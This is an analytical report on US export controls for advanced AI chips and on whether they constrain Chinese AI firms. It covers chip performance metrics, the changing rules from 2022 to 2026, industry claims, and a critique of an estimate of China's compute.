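# Do advanced-chip controls constrain Chinese AI firms that mostly run on less advanced hardware?

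## AI chips, what they are used for, and the US rules on them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sets performance limits, and companies need a licence to ship chips above those limits to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. An advanced chip is one that exceeds the limits in force at a given date. Less advanced hardware includes older generations of Nvidia chips, versions that Nvidia weakened to fit under the limits, and Chinese chips that fall short of the best American ones.

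The US controls constrain Chinese AI firms if those firms would buy or use more or better chips without them. Much of China's AI business runs on less advanced hardware, and one argument is that the controls therefore matter less than they seem to. Whether they constrain a particular firm depends on what it does with its computing power, or compute, and which property of a chip limits that work.

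### Training and inference

An AI model is in practice a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with the next batch. Training a large model takes weeks on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

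The arithmetic is much the same in both cases. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and vectors (lists of numbers). A GPU does this better than an ordinary computer processor because it has many small processors working in parallel.

The US introduced its first controls when training seemed strategic and inference seemed commercial. That distinction is now less clear. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in spring 2025 that inference had become part of making frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers run existing models to produce synthetic training data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, and each attempt requires inference. Reasoning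 models also give better answers when they use more compute on each question. A chip that is good only at inference can therefore still help a lab at the frontier.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

Three properties of a chip determine most of what it can do. One is arithmetic speed, which manufacturers quote in trillions of operations per second. This speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

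Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from its memory. It matters most when a language model writes an answer, because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. At one token per read, a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that limit. Operators can produce more tokens in total by serving many users with each read, which uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. In training, the chip uses each parameter it reads on a large batch of examples, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

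Large AI chips get their memory bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. But memory has improved more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

Interconnect, the links between chips, also matters. No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers split the model and the data across many chips, which must repeatedly exchange partial results. Slow links leave the processors idle. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. Nvidia says this is 1.5 times the rate of the previous generation, which implies 600 gigabytes per second for the A100.

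### How the rules measure a chip

The first rule appeared on 7 October 2022. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together. Its links had to carry 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation had to reach 4,800. A year later the bureau gave that product a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tidier definition:

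TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Data sheets already include it, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the number of bits. In the official example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. When a chip supports several formats, the highest product counts. The rules use the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia's brochures often show a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip.

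*NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the A100 at 624 trillion operations at 8 bits. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 4,992, a little over the limit. The H100's TPP can be worked out from its successor, the H200, because the two have the same processor die (the silicon that does the computing) and differ in memory, according to IFP. *Supercharging AI and HPC*, a product page from Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, lists the H200 at 989.4 trillion operations at 16 bits. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,830, more than three times the limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* lists the H20, a later chip that Nvidia made for China, at a peak of 296 trillion operations at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368.

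The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering a chip's link speed without changing its TPP. It sold China the A800 and H800, which were essentially the A100 and H100 with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second (Guru3D, *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*). In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged the two chips nearly identical to the originals in actual AI applications and put shipments to China in the hundreds of thousands.

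The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. It dropped interconnect from the test, according to its press release, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. The A800 had by then been lawful for about thirteen months. The H800 came later and was on the market for nearly seven months, by IFP's count.

The same rule added a second measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a buyer could otherwise have evaded a limit per chip by purchasing a larger number of smaller chips and combining them. It therefore introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. Under the 2023 rule the strictest control applies to any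 chip with:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

A lower tier covers data-centre chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips to China under a special exception after notifying the bureau. The controls do not cover chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, mainly gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800.

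Patel and colleagues thought the density rule would end special versions of Nvidia's chips for China. They wrote on 24 October 2023 that Nvidia could not get around the rule even with a new design and would have to go back to something like its 2017 chip. But sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2023) described the H20 and two smaller chips that fell just under the new limits.

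The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, so the rule could cover it only if its performance density reached 3.2. A chip with that TPP stays below 3.2 if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the H100's large die and reduced its computing power. A small, efficient chip is more likely to fail a density test. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's modest L4, for example, because of its density.

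The rule did not limit interconnect speed or memory, so Nvidia did not have to cut either in the H20. The chip kept the full 900 gigabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth, and it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and higher memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | licence | licence |
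| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | free | licence |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 3.35 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 15,830 | under 600 | 3.35 | free | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | free | free |
| H200 | 15,830 | 900 | 4.8 | licence | licence |

### From the memory controls to the H200

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory package. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the older HBM2 standard generally falls below this limit, while HBM2e and later standards generally exceed it. The rule is meant to restrict China's own chip production, which needs such memory, and does not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor. An American supplier could no longer freely sell a Chinese firm a stack of HBM3, but Nvidia could still sell it an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM3 on board.

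The H20 never failed the performance test, but in April 2025 the government applied a different provision to it, one that bars the export of even ordinary chips to China if they will go into a supercomputer above a certain size. IFP had pointed to orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It calculated that a cluster crosses the supercomputer threshold at roughly 2,700 H20s, so the buyers would have needed some 500 separate small data centres to stay within the law, which it thought unlikely. Shortly afterwards Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports conflicted with the supercomputer restriction, and sales stopped. Three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the administration said it would approve licences for the H20 and for AMD's comparable MI308.

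On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It left the 2023 limits in place, so the H200 is still classed as an advanced chip and still needs a licence. Officials previously started from a presumption of denial, but they now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

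The rules for finished chips thus began to cover memory bandwidth, which the 2022 and 2023 tests did not include. The TPP ceiling appears designed around existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,918, based on the company's figure of 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the ceiling. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists a TPP of about 30,000 for the B30A, a version meant for China, and about 60,000 for the B300.

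An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

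Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the decision shrinks the TPP gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one open to China from 23.6 times, with the H20, to 3.54 times, with the H200. This comparison covers chips that China is allowed to buy, but on 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). All these rules concern chips that cross a border, and Del Sozzo and colleagues noted in 2026 that they did not stop unsanctioned Chinese users from renting chips in data centres abroad.

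### Counting in H100-equivalents

A common unit for adding up a country's chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to one H100. On the TPP figures above, an A100 is 0.32 H100e, an H20 is 0.15, and a B300 is about 3.8.

H100-equivalents (H100e) are a convenient unit but can mislead badly. An H200 counts the same as an H100 although it reads its memory 43% faster, and an H800 counts the same although Nvidia slowed its links to other chips. The unit is most misleading for the H20. IFP puts the H20 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which roughly matches the ratio of their memory bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35 TB/s). The order for 1.3 million H20s comes to about 195,000 H100e. If the 20% advantage held for every kind of inference, which it will not, those chips would do the inference work of 1.56 million H100s. The second figure is eight times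 the first, and which one is relevant depends on what the buyers want the chips for.

The number format can also make H100e misleading. Recent Nvidia chips can compute with 4-bit numbers, but peak speed in that format overstates a chip's performance on any job that requires 8 or 16 bits. H100e also leaves out software. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute a good part of Nvidia's success to its programming system, CUDA, which they rate ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents in efficiency and in support from other developers' tools. A rival chip with the same H100e rating may therefore perform worse in practice.

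### What officials said the controls were for

Whether the controls work depends on what they were meant to do, and their official purpose has shifted. In 2022 it was mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for "military modernization", naming nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance. The chip restriction nevertheless covers the whole country, including civilian firms. One reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves technology from private companies to the armed forces. The bureau said this policy makes it harder to tell which goods will be put to a restricted use, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists thwarting the policy as one of the controls' aims.

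The 2023 rule focused on large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the first rule were nearly as capable for training, and it worried about "frontier AI models that have the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". Limiting China's frontier models is a narrower goal than denying it military AI, and an easier one to check, because one can compare the best Chinese models with the best American ones. It also leaves out much of military AI. A program that recognises targets in drone footage, for example, may be small enough to train and run on hardware that no version of the rules has covered.

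By January 2026 the goal had become relative to US capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions on H200 sales exist so that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, added in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That aim is in tension with the earlier ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H200 well suited to large-scale training as well as inference, so each sale that serves Kessler's purpose also gives a Chinese developer more of what the 2023 rule tried to withhold.

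None of these texts lists hindering ordinary Chinese commerce as a goal. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said that in writing its first rule, it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". If a Chinese online shop runs its product recommendations on five-year-old GPUs and wants nothing better, that does not mean the controls have failed to meet their stated goals.

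## The argument that the controls miss most Chinese AI companies

Since 2022, executives and analysts have argued that much of Chinese AI resembles the online shop that is content with its old GPUs. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Most Chinese AI businesses do not need advanced chips.
2. The controls cover only advanced chips.
3. So the controls have a small, or at least an uncertain, effect on Chinese AI.

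Few people have stated all three steps together. They usually give only the first and leave the listener to infer the rest, which hides the shift from counting companies to judging Chinese AI as a whole. The argument also depends on what "need" means, since some firms use old chips because they are good enough, and others because the controls prevent them from getting better ones.

### Who has made it

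The US government told Nvidia to stop selling the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, some weeks before the October rule. *Tech war*, a report from an AI conference in Shanghai by the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, then cited an employee of a Tianjin AI server maker. The employee said industrial customers, such as the iPhone assembler Foxconn, already had servers with Chinese GPUs from suppliers such as Huawei. Government customers mainly had A100s, which they used to identify criminals and monitor road traffic, and the employee thought it would be very hard to replace those with Chinese chips.

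This is some of the better evidence for the argument, because the company had put Chinese chips in its industrial servers while it could still buy A100s freely. But the account comes from one anonymous employee, who added that major customers had begun asking for Chinese components, so performance was not the only reason for the choice. The account also poses a problem for the argument, because the company's surveillance work relied on advanced chips, and surveillance was among the uses that the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to hinder.

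A second SCMP article that month reached the opposite conclusion about China's largest technology companies. It credited Nvidia's chips with results such as ByteDance cutting the training time of an image-recognition model from five days to three. Industry insiders told the paper they had no immediate substitute for these chips when training models in fields like autonomous driving.

Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, made the best-known early statement of the argument on a call with investors. Quartz dates the call to 22 November 2022. In the transcript, Baidu's *BIDU Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), chief executive Robin Li gives four reasons to expect a limited impact in the near future:

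- A large portion of Baidu's AI business did not rely much on advanced chips.
- Baidu had stocked enough advanced chips for the rest.
- Alternatives to the restricted chips worked almost as well.
- The restrictions did not cover chips for cars.

Only the point about the "large portion" supports the claim that Chinese firms do not need advanced chips, because a stockpile is useful only to a company that needs them. Baidu's AI business was also different then. Its cloud division sold traffic management to 63 cities and image recognition for checking goods in factories. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after the call, and large language models soon became a much bigger part of what Chinese technology companies wanted to build.

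Charlie Chai, a Shanghai-based analyst at 86Research, made the most quoted remark the following spring, in a Reuters story that Taipei Times (2023) carried on 7 May. He said the AI companies his firm talked to saw the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". Asia Financial's *US Chip Sanctions Have Hardly Impacted China's AI Capability*, a longer copy of the story, reports that China's biggest technology companies were buying the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Industry experts expected it to take 10% to 30% longer on some tasks and perhaps to double some costs. One unnamed source said this meant paying $20 million for a training run instead of $10 million, and that the extra expense was no problem for Alibaba or Baidu.

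Charlie Chai was describing firms that had nearly the best chips in the world, so his remark is evidence that the controls were weak in early 2023, not that Chinese firms could do without advanced chips. Tencent, the games and messaging company, estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, so better hardware mattered to it. A company that pays twice as much for a training run is also constrained, even if it can easily afford the bill. Naveen Rao, who ran an American startup that helped companies train models on limited hardware, told Reuters he did not expect the H800's slower links to be a barrier for something like ten years, but the 2023 rule ended sales of the chip about six months later.

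Baidu kept its conclusion after that but changed its reasons. In November 2023, Robin Li said the company had enough chips for the near term but warned that the restrictions could force China's language models to consolidate, according to Fortune (2023). A week earlier, Alibaba had shelved a plan to spin off its cloud division, blaming uncertainty over the controls. In early 2024, Robin Li said Baidu's chips were sufficient for many applications and that its software would let it train and run models on less advanced hardware. The journalist Li (2024) reported that he also conceded Baidu might lose access to the most advanced GPUs. By May 2025, the United States had blocked the H20 too, and a Baidu vice president pointed to Chinese chips and more efficient software instead, Business Recorder (2025) reported. Over two and a half years, Baidu went from saying that most of its work did not need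 advanced chips to saying that it had substitutes for them. Executives have a reason to reassure investors on these calls, so their concessions are probably more informative than their reassurances.

### The narrower version of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Most analysts who commented on it in the following two weeks conceded that frontier training would suffer and defended only the part of the old argument about everyday use.

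Tao (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. But Xiang thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said chips from Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks. A state newspaper has little reason to advertise a Chinese weakness, which makes Xiang's admission about the gap more credible.

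Other analysts also distinguish between training and inference. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, said Chinese chips could support some inference but that frontier training required the most advanced processors, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Sun still expected Chinese companies to keep expanding the use of existing AI in industry. The consultancy ABI Research predicted that China's training of large models might be stunted while inference thrived.

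One detail in Tao's article does not fit this division. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, and the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said companies that had planned to use it for inference would have to revise their plans. Those companies preferred an advanced chip for running finished models, though they may manage with Chinese chips.

### What the claim about "most" firms rests on

None of these executives and analysts gave a figure for the share of Chinese AI firms that use less advanced chips, and there appears to be no public census. The claim rests on a few statements and on the inference that a lot of commercial AI, such as inspecting parts on a production line, uses small models that modest hardware can run. Robin Li's "large portion" was about one company, and he did not say whether he meant revenue, customers or compute. Charlie Chai was reporting conversations with an unspecified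 set of companies, and the Tianjin employee knew one firm's customers.

That inference is reasonable, and the claim is probably true if one counts every business that uses AI, but the result depends heavily on which businesses one counts. A factory that rents image recognition from Baidu's cloud may own no AI chips and so look unaffected, yet it relies on Baidu's supply. Alibaba expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and not return to its previous pace until 2028, according to EconoTimes. If a chip shortage is the reason, the controls will affect some Alibaba customers that have never tried to buy a GPU.

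The step about what the controls cover has also become less accurate. It was always roughly right for finished chips, although the government blocked the H20 in 2025 even though it was below the performance limits. But the United States also restricts things that Chinese companies need to make their own, weaker chips. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen noted in Rhodium Group's report *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that Huawei's Ascend AI processors depended wholly on high-bandwidth memory imported from Korea, which the December 2024 controls cut off. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), industry insiders expected the November 2026 rule to disrupt the supply of AI chips in China in the short term, though they said much would depend on enforcement and on how much Chinese manufacturers could produce. Companies that are satisfied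 with Huawei's chips can therefore still run short of them because of American rules.

### Firms, compute and frontier models

People who say that the controls miss most of Chinese AI may mean any of these:

- Most firms are unaffected.
- Most compute is unaffected, meaning that the people using it would not want more or better chips for that work.
- Frontier development is unaffected.

The controls can constrain a small share of firms that use most of the compute. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 AI firms and 1,000 units of compute. Five large firms use 800 units, or 160 each, and train every frontier model. They want more and better chips but cannot buy them. The other 95 share 200 units, about two each, and are satisfied with what they have.

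In this country, the controls don't affect 95 of the 100 firms, but they constrain the other five, which own 80% of the compute and do all the frontier development. If those five would have doubled their compute without the controls, the country would have 1,800 units instead of 1,000, so the controls have reduced its total compute by 44%.

The outcome also depends on what the five are short of. Suppose they use 200 of their 800 units for training and 600 for inference:

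| What the five large firms lack | Firms unaffected | Compute unaffected | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for both training and inference | 95% | 20% | slowed |
| Chips for training only | 95% | 80% | slowed |
| Chips for inference only | 95% | 40% | not slowed |

The share of unaffected firms is the same in every row, so it can't be used to work out which situation the country is in. When only training is short of chips, every frontier model arrives late, even though most firms and most compute are unaffected. When only inference is short of chips, the frontier models arrive on time, but the large firms cannot serve everyone who wants to use them. That could easily happen if a company gave its best chips to its researchers and made its customers wait.

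The numbers are invented, but Chinese chip buying does appear to be concentrated in a few large companies. Data Center Dynamics cites reports from August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba planned to spend $1 billion on chips for delivery that year and had earmarked another $4 billion. Counting firms gives these four companies very little weight, despite their $5 billion in planned spending.

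This also affects evidence from interviews. Someone who interviews ten of the 100 firms at random has a 58% chance of missing all five large ones, and would then hear only that the controls are no trouble. Charlie Chai's contacts were not a random sample and may well have included the largest firms, but a general report of what "AI companies" say is hard to interpret without knowing which companies they are.

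There is evidence against the claim that most compute is unaffected. In June 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) attributed the rationing to a lack of chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model briefly topped app-store charts outside China, had a similar problem in January 2025. Goujon and colleagues write that the company's limited compute could not cope with the rush of new users. Both cases concern inference, which proponents of the argument usually assume is safe from the controls. However, neither case shows how much of China's compute was in short supply, and an American company might also have struggled with a sudden rush like DeepSeek's.

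### Wide use against the best model

The most persuasive version of the argument is that the frontier matters less than people think, not that frontier development is unaffected. Diana Choyleva, of the consultancy Enodo Economics, makes this kind of case in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* (2026). She argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely, and that for Asia this may matter more than who has the smartest new model.

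A developer has to train a model only once. If it publishes the parameters, any company with suitable hardware can run a copy, and most of the economic benefit comes from running the model in offices, factories and hospitals. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a similar model. Goujon and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek had broken a barrier to the spread of AI, though it had not removed the need for large amounts of compute. Tao cites an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, that over 700 million people in China had tried generative AI by mid-2026. On this view, it makes sense to count firms and users, because the benefits are spread among them.

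But wide use needs compute too. According to the same Rhodium report, American cloud companies expected cheaper models to raise total demand for inference as more people found uses for them. Reasoning models add to this demand because they use more compute per answer. The 95 small firms in the example also depend on someone continuing to train good models. If the five large firms fall behind, the small firms can keep using the models they have, but their upgrades will come later or from abroad.

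Defenders of the controls respond that the United States was never trying to stop most Chinese AI companies. The main concern stated in the 2023 rule was frontier models with military uses. Goujon and colleagues see a similar aim in a January 2025 rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, which the Trump administration scrapped before it took effect. They infer that the rule was meant to keep large-scale frontier training in the United States and trusted partner countries, and to deny China advanced compute altogether. If the controls slow five firms in a hundred and spare the rest, their designers should expect 95% of firms in a survey to report no effect.

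The designers may also have expected a slow start. A chip industry executive who had discussed the 2022 rule with regulators told Reuters that they had to avoid immediate disruption and still "over time degrade China's capability". Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in May 2023 that the gap between Chinese and American chips would grow quickly because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, if the price of compute had not fallen, a company that spent $10 million on a training run in May 2023 would have needed between $113 million and $1.28 billion for one by November 2026. The price of compute has fallen, so these figures are too high, but they still show why a company might tolerate a doubled bill in 2023 and not a few years later.

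Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, told Reuters he thought the industry had stopped expecting ever-larger models. He said the restriction would have had much more impact if that expectation had held.

The controls were intended to hit the top firms, which doesn't prove that they have, and the most direct testimony comes from the firms themselves. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). In the same article, James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said Chinese AI firms still depended heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both spoke within days of the rule, so they were predicting its effects, and a company whose model is late may have a reason to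 blame the rule. Alibaba reported that week that quarterly revenue from its AI cloud and compute services had risen 53% in a year, so AI use had grown fast despite the earlier controls.

The two sides partly disagree about values, since someone who cares mainly about Chinese productivity will look at different evidence from someone who cares about advanced weapons. But several factual questions would narrow the dispute:

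1. How concentrated is China's compute? If a handful of firms use most of it, the number of unaffected firms says little about Chinese AI as a whole.
2. Would firms on older or Chinese chips buy better ones if they could? Their current hardware cannot answer this, but their past orders can, and so can the prices they pay for restricted chips.
3. Can less advanced chips run current models at a tolerable cost, and does China have enough of them? The case for wide use fails if the answer to either part is no.
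4. Can a developer train a frontier model on those chips, and how much extra time and money does it take? A small penalty would undermine the defence of the controls.
5. How much advanced compute do Chinese firms rent abroad, and will the November 2026 rule stop them? The more they have relied on renting, the less the earlier period reveals about what the controls can do.
6. Are the best Chinese models falling further behind the best American ones? A steady lag of a few months would hardly matter to most users, whereas a growing one would eventually reach the firms that now seem unaffected.

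## Which firms and uses account for China's demand for compute

No public register shows who uses China's AI chips, but one can estimate it from the work the chips do. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated how many chips each of the country's main AI workloads uses and arrived at a national total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The estimate involves a lot of acknowledged guesswork, and one step contains a mistake, but the article shows its working, so readers can see which assumptions matter.

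### From workloads to 2.8 million chips

The calculation has five steps:

1. Inference in China keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Operators cannot keep every chip busy, because demand drops at night and they hold some capacity back for surges. ChinaTalk assumed that chips in service work 55% of the time, and 237,000 divided by 0.55 is 431,000.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumed that a training chip runs for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, which is 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives 128,000 chips.
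4. The two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do all this work.
5. ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk based its training figure on DeepSeek's statement that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. It raised that number by half because, in its view, Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute. It then added up the likely training runs of five large companies, ten mid-sized developers and five state or military-linked bodies, along with video and image models, driving simulation and research experiments. The total equals about 71 runs of V3's size.

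The result depends most on the 20% in the last step. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total between 5.6 million (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%). Its separate count of chip supplies came to about 2.7 million, and the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any reasonable supply figure would have fallen within such a wide range.

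The last step also counts idle time twice. ChinaTalk divided 558,000 chips by 20%, the assumed share of all chips working at any moment, but the 558,000 already allows for inference chips standing idle 45% of the time and training chips standing idle for eight months of the year. The number to divide is the number of chips working at any moment, which is 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing the sum, 271,000, by 20% gives a national total of 1.36 million, about half of ChinaTalk's figure.

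Reading the 20% as the share of purchased chips that have entered service could rescue the calculation, but that reading is hard to believe. It would mean that companies that say they are short of chips have four in five of the chips they bought in transit, in storage or waiting for installation.

### What the chips do

The 20% scales every workload equally, so the mistake does not affect ChinaTalk's split of demand between uses. The table divides ChinaTalk's figures for busy inference chips by 55% to get the number of chips in service.

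| Use | H100e busy on average | H100e in service | Share of chips in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers calling a model | 50,000 | 91,000 | 16% |
| Surveillance, military-linked and industrial systems | 45,000 | 82,000 | 15% |
| Recommendation in shopping and video apps | 30,000 | 55,000 | 10% |
| Casual chatbot users | 1,000 | 2,000 | under 1% |
| Other inference, such as regular chatbot users, video generation and foreign users | 111,000 | 202,000 | 36% |
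| Training | 34,000 | 128,000 | 23% |

On these numbers, more than three quarters of the chips in service run finished models, which is called inference. Weaker chips can do much of that work, which seems to support the argument that the controls leave most of Chinese AI unaffected. But training requires China's best chips, according to ChinaTalk, which names the H800 and smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. It concludes that China could have plenty of compute for inference and still be limited in how fast it trains its next frontier models.

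Some of the individual figures are shaky, such as ChinaTalk's estimate for business customers. It started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would keep about 41,000 H100e busy at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. ChinaTalk then added a rough allowance for Microsoft, Anthropic and Google and put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total.

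That percentage was a judgement about how deeply Chinese companies had built AI into their work, and it may already be too low. By June 2026, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year on ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, up from 100 at the end of 2025, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). This one Chinese provider had therefore matched the number in OpenAI's 2025 report.

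ChinaTalk's figure for recommendation also looks low compared with Meta's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. It cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose advertisements and posts. If that split still held at the end of the year, Meta had over a million H100e for recommendation. ChinaTalk's estimate of 30,000 fully used chips would rise to only 150,000 even at 20% utilisation, and it is meant to cover Douyin, Taobao, Kuaishou and Pinduoduo combined. ChinaTalk notes that much of this work in China runs on specialised or smaller chips. The companies may prefer such chips, or they may use them because they cannot get the chips Meta has.

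ChinaTalk is least confident about the 45,000 for surveillance and similar systems. China has 600 to 700 million cameras. A small chip in or near the camera can detect a person, but recognising the same person across many cameras may take data-centre hardware. There is almost no public information about military use.

ChinaTalk's figure of 1,000 H100e for casual users does not fit the rest of its estimate. It assumes 300 million people who use about 1,000 tokens a day each. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, serving them would take about 15,600 H100e. The lower figure is possible if casual users mostly use small models, but then the rate of 0.8 million is wrong for them, and perhaps for other users too.

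### Far more tokens than the estimate allows

The National Data Administration, China's main data regulator, disclosed that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, Gordon (2026) reported for Fortune that April in *火热的IPO、AI智能体热潮,以及“词元”*. As a reader commenting on ChinaTalk pointed out, this would keep 7.3 million H100e busy at ChinaTalk's rate of 19.2 million tokens a day per H100e. That is 31 times the 237,000 in the estimate, and well over twice the number of chips China owns according to the estimate.

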